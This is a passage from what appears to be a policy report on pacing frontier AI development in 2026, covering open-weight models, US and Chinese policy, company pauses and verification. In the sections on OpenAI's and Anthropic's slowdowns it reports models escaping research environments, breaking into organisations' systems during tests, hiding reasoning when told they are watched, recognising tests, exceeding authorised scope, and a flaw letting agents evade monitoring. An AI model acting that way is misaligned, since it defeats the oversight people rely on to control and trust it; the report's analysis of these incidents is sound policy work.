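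A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous knowledge out. Moonshot removed hazardous cyber material from K3.1 Pro's training data and said this lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points. But the model scored 81 on Moonshot's own cybersecurity test, up from its predecessor's 33. Moonshot concluded that better coding data had improved the model's hacking as a side effect. If both figures refer to the same test, the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

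An open model also has no single operator for a government to inspect. The size of the best open models restores some control, because few people own the hardware to run them. K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia cards, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Most people will therefore rent access from a cloud company, which can monitor them. Less capable models need less equipment. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single graphics card scored 23 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, while the best able to run on a single server scored only ten points below.

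Criminals use closed models too. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* mentions a Forbes report of a hacker who attacked as many as 100 organisations with AI agents that included DeepSeek, Kimi and an older version of Claude. Anthropic can ban a customer like that, but Moonshot can't stop anyone from using a copy of Kimi on a private server.

Finally, other developers can build on what a company publishes. Along with the weights of Kimi K3, the model before K3.1, Moonshot published a technical report and three of the tools it had used for training. Moonshot says in *Kimi K3开放日* that it hopes these will help readers train their own next models. This is a problem for rules such as Amodei's waiting period, which would stop a company from using its newest model for AI research. An open-weight developer might agree to wait, but it couldn't make others who had the weights wait too.

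### Spreading capabilities and advancing the frontier

A new open-weight model usually gives many people an ability that a few companies already had. It may also help someone advance the frontier. Supporters of pacing who fear a wave of cyberattacks worry about wider access itself, while those who fear the first system capable of taking over worry about wider access mainly if it brings that system closer.

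Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so the leaders rarely get a better model from an open release than they already have, but they may get better methods. Moonshot says the techniques behind K3 extract 2.5 times as much capability from each unit of compute. If that figure is even roughly right, American companies can adopt the same techniques and apply them to far more chips.

Publication also makes the followers less dependent on the leaders. If five Chinese companies each discover one useful improvement in a year and publish it, each company has five improvements instead of one. In the catch-up model, publication raises *a*, the share of its speed that a follower would keep if the leader stopped. Current estimates of *a* already reflect this effect, because Chinese developers have published their work for years. If they stopped publishing, *a* would probably fall.

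Open models also affect the leaders' finances. Xataka cites a report that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and argues that competition from nearly free models makes a recovery harder. Lower profits would leave the leaders less to spend on their next models. But competition also gives them a reason to hurry, since a model loses much of its commercial value once a cheap equivalent appears. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

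A company that voluntarily slows down could lose customers to open models. According to Hindustan Times, the three weeks without Fable prompted many businesses to reconsider their dependence on individual AI companies and to experiment with open alternatives. Those businesses could rent Chinese models from American cloud companies, so the leader could lose customers even if Chinese companies earned little from it.

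### Open releases during the slowdown debate

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month, at about the time of the employees' letter on pacing. K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular tests. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test found its cyber skills far behind the frontier, and that its mathematics was also far behind.

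The calls to slow down had no visible effect on Chinese releases. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models in September from ten leading Chinese AI companies, according to UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢*. The count includes image and speech generators but excludes models adapted from someone else's. The testing site BenchLM counted only large language models, from eight Chinese companies, and found 2 in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. American companies released 59 over the same nine months. American releases also continued in September, when the main laboratories launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models, by NDTV's count.

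These counts are a poor guide to how fast anyone was advancing. Many of the September models were small and cheap, because agents process so much text that customers want low prices. Most must also have been in development well before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, so they can't show how their makers responded to it. Alibaba provided better evidence ten days after the essay, when it announced plans for Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with about 2.4 trillion in its latest flagship. A DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he rejected pacing because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit.

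Open models became more capable at hacking in the autumn. Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Colville reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 beat it by only three percentage points on an important cybersecurity test. The British finding about K3 came from a different test, so comparing the two results doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement, but together with Moonshot's own scores they suggest a large improvement in under four months. Moonshot argued that publishing the weights would put cyber defence in more hands, "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems".

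The French company Mistral also released the weights of its Large 4 that week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, while Baidu released a base model and Tencent promised the weights of its new Hy4 without giving a date. In August, Alibaba had promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open model in its top range. But in November it released the successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, by subscription only and announced no plan to open it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Chinese companies publish weights partly for commercial reasons, and they may stop when those reasons change.

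American companies returned to open weights during the same months. In October the start-up Reflection released Beam, which *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) called the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The companies wanted to win back developers. Chinese models processed 73% of the text on the model marketplace OpenRouter in the week to 3 December, and American models 19%, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (UA.News, 2026). OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and American models still had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.

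So far, these American releases have probably done little to spread dangerous capabilities, because Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. American and Chinese developers also draw on each other's work. Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own open family, Nemotron.

### Washington's debate on restrictions

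K3 alarmed the Trump administration. Senior officials spent weeks discussing whether to sanction Chinese makers of open models, put them on a trade blacklist or ban American cloud companies from doing business with them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They also considered milder steps, such as limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings to businesses, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In July the White House leaned towards banning particular models rather than all Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

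The industry divided largely along commercial lines. An open letter of 24 July urged Washington not to restrict downloadable models, and its backers grew from 25 companies to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Its leading supporter was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to those models. OpenAI signed too, although the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

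Anthropic refused to sign the letter because Amodei disagreed with its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote on 27 July that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). He wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models.

The administration rejected that approach. On 4 August, officials told the leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models were also exempt, so the programme covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills. Xinhua's sources said open models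 might have to be tested later if their capabilities jumped. The programme is voluntary, so including Moonshot would have achieved little unless Moonshot agreed to take part.

American officials were meanwhile taking more control of closed models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves private releases. The government had refused to slow the leading developers, yet it was restricting their releases while leaving the open-weight developers behind them free to publish. This gave customers another reason to try open models.

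Washington's later measures affect who uses Chinese models and not whether anyone publishes them:

- On 1 September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from adversary countries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*.
- In October, the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models as suppliers to civilian federal agencies. Brand and Lambert found it unclear whether this covers American models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.
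- By the middle of October, the government had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

American policy could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their victories in November. Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already called in July for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models.

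Beijing has more power than Washington to stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies abroad. Open-source technology would be approved automatically, so Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted, but the procedure could become a real control if the government removed that exception. Chinese developers already have to register public-facing models before launch, but Qian finds in *China's AI Landscape* that they rarely register new versions and that the system mainly protects public discourse and social stability within China. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said at a conference in November that the company was looking into restricting some of its models' capabilities.

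### Whether safety rules protect closed developers

Critics of pacing accuse the leaders of proposing rules that only they can meet. Xataka points out that Amodei's September essay never mentions open weights, and argues that closed laboratories could easily comply with almost everything in it, while open ones could not. A closed developer can certify how its model will behave because it controls every copy, but an open developer can't because any user can remove the safeguards. Xataka takes this argument from a VentureBeat article, which compared the plan to SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed because of its effect on small developers and open source.

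Xataka also objects to the antitrust exemption that Amodei wants so that American companies can coordinate. Those companies would negotiate the limits among themselves, and developers such as Mistral would have to accept the result. Since Qwen and DeepSeek are already on servers around the world, the rules would mostly hold back American and European open developers, the ones best placed to compete with them.

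A law that required developers to monitor every user or to switch a model off in an emergency would amount to a ban on open release, because an open developer can't promise to do either. But open developers could comply with a rule that required testing before the weights are released. Moonshot waited 12 days between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, and outsiders could have tested it then. Tencent published safety results for Hy4 before releasing its weights. Its specialists reported no outstanding danger from the model's hacking ability, and Hy4 scored only 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments.

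A useful test of an open model would have to examine it with its safeguards removed, because attackers can use it in that form. An open model might then fail where an equally capable closed one passed, which would put open developers at a disadvantage, and closed companies would profit. But the disadvantage would come from a real difference in risk, and neither side's financial interests are evidence of how large that difference is.

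Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that the proposed laws require almost nothing of open models. He argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets people publish any open model they like. In his view, the FRONTIER Act puts heavy requirements on closed laboratories and in practice none on open models. The AI Kill Switch Act can't apply to open models at all, partly because it covers only models that a company hosts.

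An exemption for open models could also encourage a company facing a long delay for a closed model to publish the weights instead, a step that nobody can reverse. The leaders are unlikely to do this because they make their money from closed models, but a follower with few paying customers would lose much less revenue.

How much this gap in the law matters depends on how far open models lag behind the leaders' models. It currently allows the public to have models about as capable as the leaders' were four months earlier, but that lag would shrink if only the leaders slowed down.

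mtslive suggests that open models' dependence on American ones might slow them too, with "no treaty required". On the evidence about drafting, they would slow by less than the leaders and so keep gaining on them. mtslive proposes that somebody measure how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. That would go a long way towards settling the value of *a*. Even a very low value would do nothing about models that are already public.

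### Measures that work if foreign developers publish anyway

A government that can't stop foreign developers from publishing model weights can still set rules for its own developers and prepare for what others release. Some of the available measures lose more of their value than others when developers abroad don't cooperate.

| Measure | If every developer complies | If foreign developers publish anyway |
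|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developers can monitor a model before they give up control of it | It helps only with domestic models that are better than any public one |
| Testing before publication | Testers find dangerous abilities while it is still possible to withhold the weights | Domestic tests show defenders what similar foreign models may soon do |
| Limits above a capability level | The most dangerous models stay closed | The limit delays public access until a foreign equivalent appears |
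| Preparing defences | Fewer attacks succeed | Its value is the same, and the need for it is greater |

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model as a service and publishes the weights only after seeing how people use or misuse it. Moonshot's staged release was very short, at 12 days. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a longer-term bargain. American laboratories could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, and in return they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk assessment. This would give developers an alternative to Chinese models, though Chinese companies could use the American weights too.

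Strict rules for a model weaker than China's K3.1 Pro would achieve very little. If the government had blocked Amazon's Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded K3.1 Pro, which is stronger. A sensible rule might exempt any open model that is no more capable than the best one already public, and require tests for the rest. Testers would have to compare models separately on each dangerous skill, since a model can be behind in general but ahead in biology.

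A limit on open releases above a set capability level has much the same effect. If an American company would have published a dangerous model in January and a Chinese company publishes an equal one in May, banning the American release delays public access by four months. For now, such a ban would rarely affect anyone, because the American companies ahead of Moonshot keep their best models closed. It would matter more if Reflection or Amazon overtook the Chinese open developers.

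Bans on government purchases or cloud hosting of Chinese models discourage law-abiding businesses from using them but don't stop an attacker who has suitable hardware. The bans could still slow the followers indirectly by reducing their income.

Preparing defences doesn't require anyone else's consent. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, which let them find and fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, the White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic warned about Mythos's abilities in April, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November, so defenders had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. It is harder to prepare for other dangers, such as a new disease, because there is no equivalent of a software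 patch that a company can distribute in hours.

Slowing the leaders has a mixed effect on this preparation time. Suppose the leaders are four months from a new hacking ability at full speed, and the open developers are four months behind them. Without a slowdown, the closed model arrives in month 4 and its open equivalent in month 8, so defenders have four months to work with the closed model. If the leaders slow to half speed, the closed model arrives in month 8, and the catch-up model gives the following dates for the open one.

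| Value of a | Open equivalent arrives | Time defenders have with the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 8 | None |
| 0.75 | Month 9.1 | 1.1 months |
| 0.5 | Month 10.7 | 2.7 months |
| 0.25 | Month 12.8 | 4.8 months |

Unless *a* is 1, the slowdown postpones the day when attackers can download the new ability. But for the values of *a* that the evidence on drafting supports, it also shortens the period in which only defenders have it. The slowdown therefore helps defenders who can use the extra time without the new model, for example by replacing old software, and hurts those who need the model to find their weaknesses.

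Withholding models from the public gives defenders more time than training them more slowly. Suppose the leaders keep their full speed but give each new model only to vetted defenders for its first six months. If *a* is 0.5, the delay adds three months to the open developers' lag, by the arithmetic for delayed releases, so the open equivalent arrives in month 11 and defenders have seven months with the closed model. This assumes that nobody distils the model through a defender's account. Withholding the model also leaves the leaders free to use it to build its successor, so a government that wanted both stronger cyber defences and slower recursive self-improvement would need a separate rule for each.

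## What happened when AI developers slowed down, 2023 to 2026

The first famous call to slow AI down was an open letter in March 2023 calling for laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others, according to Gizmodo. No government enacted the pause and no leading developer observed it. Musk launched his own AI company a few months later. The episode suggests that developers don't stop just because they are asked, but since no leading developer stopped, it can't show what followers do when leaders stop.

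In 2026 several companies voluntarily slowed down for weeks or months at a time. They slowed different stages of development, from the release of a finished model to the training of the next one. The stage a company slows largely determines whether a slowdown could delay the first dangerous system, gain time for safety work or cause a careful company to lose its lead.

### Anthropic's delay of Mythos

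Anthropic withheld Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, from general release between February and June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic's motives, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, so customers who couldn't get Mythos could buy another new model.

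Anthropic had already built Mythos and could use it internally, so the delay did not postpone the first dangerous system. The extra time mainly helped defenders, because Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. This protection was incomplete, since an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

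Amodei's estimate of the loss probably refers to the lead in released models, because Anthropic could keep training in the meantime. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

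### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI began by restricting the staff who had been using a model trained for long-running tasks, after the model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that the company paused access, built new tests and a system for monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

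The attack on Hugging Face led to a much larger slowdown, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 18 August, many Astra projects were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI restarted the reinforcement-learning run it had put on hold on 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026).

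Journalists differed on how much training OpenAI had paused. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in "frontier training efforts". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described a pause in "some aspects of AI training", which is more accurate because OpenAI continued smaller runs while the largest was on hold.

OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and from its other systems, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Greg Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI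 takeover*.

The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered all of OpenAI's research, about 83% of the company's compute (1/1.2) would remain for the research itself. By the square-root rule for converting compute into research speed, research would then run at about 91% of its former speed, a loss of more than four weeks over a year. The actual loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the research, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

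Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, but the company released it in early September anyway. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's own research from 2025 had already shown that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning.

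### Why the companies slowed in August

Anthropic also slowed down that summer, pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its own models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Two leading developers were then holding back at once, which was the closest the industry came to a joint slowdown. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement bound the developers.

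Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter on pacing for the pauses. The evidence for that is thin, because OpenAI gave the attack and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons for pausing. Even the commentator known as Roon, who suggested the pauses were a success for the letter, hoped that next time companies would act before they lost control of anything.

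Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations. The companies might have wanted to limit their spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run out of compute. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That same month, Altman was discussing with his staff whether to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing a training run because it can use the chips to serve customers. But a shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI spent the time rebuilding its security.

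The August slowdown helped safety work far more than it delayed dangerous AI. OpenAI's research environments became harder to escape from, which reduced a danger that had already caused real damage. But the slowdown probably delayed the first dangerous system anywhere only slightly, if at all, because it lasted just two weeks and other companies kept going. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with one of those companies, Meta, in an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI also kept its place at the frontier, since it launched Astra within weeks.

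### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused again in late September, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

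During the slowdown, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several flaws that the company had not known about. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have exploited to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported the flaw and corrected versions of Brotli have since been released, so some of the benefit went to companies that had not slowed down.

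Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. It must have planned the launch well before then, so it was hardly taking advantage of OpenAI's difficulties. Still, a release like this puts a company at a disadvantage if it pauses alone.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the model protected the public from a known fault, but the capability remained because OpenAI still had the model. The delay gained time for safety work only to the extent that researchers used it to find out why the model had exceeded its scope.

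### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic says its delay in the autumn, unlike the OpenAI pauses, did not follow an incident. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The company has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Under a separate rule, when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it must wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research but may use it for safety work immediately.

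According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't measure how serious the issues were, and Amodei said AI was uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

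Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of an American rival whose progress didn't depend on it, a complete stop of six weeks would halve that lead. The same stop would shorten its lead over a Chinese developer by only three weeks if that developer kept half its speed while the leaders were stopped (*a* = 0.5).

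While it delayed pretraining, Anthropic could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, which now uses far more of the leading companies' compute than pretraining does. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. The delay will matter more later, when Anthropic would otherwise have had a stronger base model to improve.

Google kept releasing models throughout. It has launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November and by Google's account ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month. Both companies must have begun this work before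 Anthropic's delay, so the releases aren't a response to it. But they show why the delay can't hold back the frontier by itself, since if Google was going to reach a dangerous level of capability at about the same time as Anthropic, it still will.

Of these slowdowns, Anthropic's delay is the most likely to have gained time for safety work, because the company acted before any failure was known and before training the model. It is also the most likely to reduce a careful company's lead, if Anthropic is one.

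### Whether the measurements show an effect

Growth in the best ECI score had not dipped by September 2026, as it should have if the pauses had noticeably held back the frontier. Epoch AI put the frontier's growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. However, most of the work on Astra came before the August pause, so its score is a poor test of the pause's effect.

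Pauses this short would be hard to detect in any case. The table shows how much progress would be lost if every leader stopped all capabilities work, assuming growth of 14 ECI points a year. The last column uses the catch-up model with *a* = 0.5. The six-month row matches the pause requested in the 2023 letter.

| Length of a complete stop | ECI points lost | Reduction in the follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
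| 2 weeks | 0.5 | 1 week |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3 weeks |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 2 months |
| 6 months | 7 | 3 months |

A single ECI score is uncertain by about three points either way, and lag estimates by a month or two, so only a stop of four months or more would stand out clearly. Even that is true only if all the leaders stopped everything, and in practice one or two companies slowed some of their work. The frontier score is the score of whichever company is ahead, so if OpenAI pauses while Google and Anthropic continue, the pause may not affect the index at all. Mythos was delayed for four months, but that was a delay in release, and OpenAI released a new model in the middle of it.

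The followers' lag is also hard to interpret. A slowdown by the leaders should shorten it, but in the same months American companies made their models harder to distil and the US government restricted Chinese access to rented chips, and both measures should lengthen it. Even if the lag grows over the next year, the slowdowns may have shortened it by less than the other measures lengthened it.

Faster research can also hide a slowdown. METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company that doubled its rate of progress but stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 77% more progress over a year than at its old rate, so the trend would show an acceleration despite the stop.

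So the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that the slowdowns failed, and it doesn't support the leaders' optimism either. No Chinese developer took the lead during these pauses, but even a follower that lost no speed would need the leader to stop completely for six months to close a six-month gap.

### Whether outsiders can check a declared delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining. Outsiders also won't see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. In August, OpenAI likewise would not say when its slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to normal speed, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a report from The Guardian.

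The best evidence that Anthropic postponed something is its S-1, the document it filed with US regulators before listing its shares. In that filing, dated 26 October, the company wrote that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that some date probably moved. But the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

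Tech Trenches is also suspicious of the timing, because the delay was a risk to investors before the listing and became evidence of safety leadership eleven days after it. The shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei published his essay, but Tech Trenches concedes that this proves little because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

A slowdown is hard to verify, partly because of the technology. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Checking whether a company has slowed down therefore requires access inside the company.

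Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, says embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. He calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The first outside reviews give this idea some support. METR measured the speed of internal progress at Anthropic, which the public could not do, and attributed around 80% of the increase to the company's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability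 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which is a good reason for evaluators to stay at the company.

The 14-day rule would be the easiest of the current measures to verify. Evaluators could examine records of which computing jobs used the new model during those two weeks, though they would still have to distinguish capabilities research from exempt safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking compliance with the rule or publishing such records.

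A postponed training run is harder to verify because evaluators can only measure the delay against the company's plan. If a company gave evaluators its training schedule long before announcing any change, it could not later invent an earlier planned start date, but it could still submit a schedule it never expected to meet.

Published measurements could help a little in detecting pauses. In November OpenAI decided to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss, although the figures are commercially sensitive. A long gap in pretraining might appear in those figures as a flat stretch, but a pause in reinforcement learning, such as the one in August, would not.

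### What became of pledges to pause

Companies had promised to stop under certain conditions long before they did so. Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to release a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. It also promised to define each level of risk before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections but without the promised full definition of the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company said its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

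Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when competition led it to drop its policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was applying the replacement argument to its own decision, and OpenAI's 2025 provision for relaxing its safety requirements rests on similar reasoning.

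Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. The November delay does not depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic can end it whenever it is satisfied with its own progress.

Anthropic's promises have been a poor guide to its actions. It was already withholding Mythos in the month it abandoned its pledge to pause, and it postponed pretraining later that year though no pledge required it to. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next, and the rival can rely very little on a delay that Anthropic can end whenever it chooses.

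## What earlier limits on research achieved when others were not bound

The AI slowdowns of 2026 were too short to show what followers do when leaders hold back for years. Some limits on biological research lasted much longer. In the four cases below, leading researchers slowed down or promised restraint while others carried on, or could have. Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they differ in who had to stop and in what anyone else could gain by continuing.

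### Stem cells and the American funding limit

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money to pay for research on existing cell lines (self-renewing cultures of cells), but not for creating or studying new ones. He acted for ethical reasons and did not set out to slow the field. Companies, donors and state governments could still pay for work on new lines, and the policy did not apply to scientists abroad.

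Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on American research. They took 16 papers on these cells that government scientists had singled out as important before the policy, and counted how often later papers cited them each year. They then compared citations by American authors with citations by authors elsewhere.

That comparison alone could mislead, because other countries were catching up with American science in general. The economists therefore made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also a 1998 American breakthrough and had spread abroad at a similar rate, but no policy restricted it. If American scientists lost more ground in stem cells than in RNA interference, the stem cell policy was probably the cause.

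American follow-on research fell about 51% short in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year of the data, the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

The top 25 American universities recovered almost fully after 2003, but other American institutions recovered only partly. Famous universities could raise private money, and by 2006 donors had given the Harvard Stem Cell Institute about $50 million. Anyone who combined private money for new cell lines with federal grants had to run two separate laboratories, which took time to set up. Other Americans worked with colleagues abroad, and after 2001 there was no shortfall in papers with both American and foreign authors.

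The 51% drop in 2001 came too early for a policy announced that August to explain much of it, since a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold. Pacing could have a similar side effect if companies had to wait a long time to learn what a law would allow.

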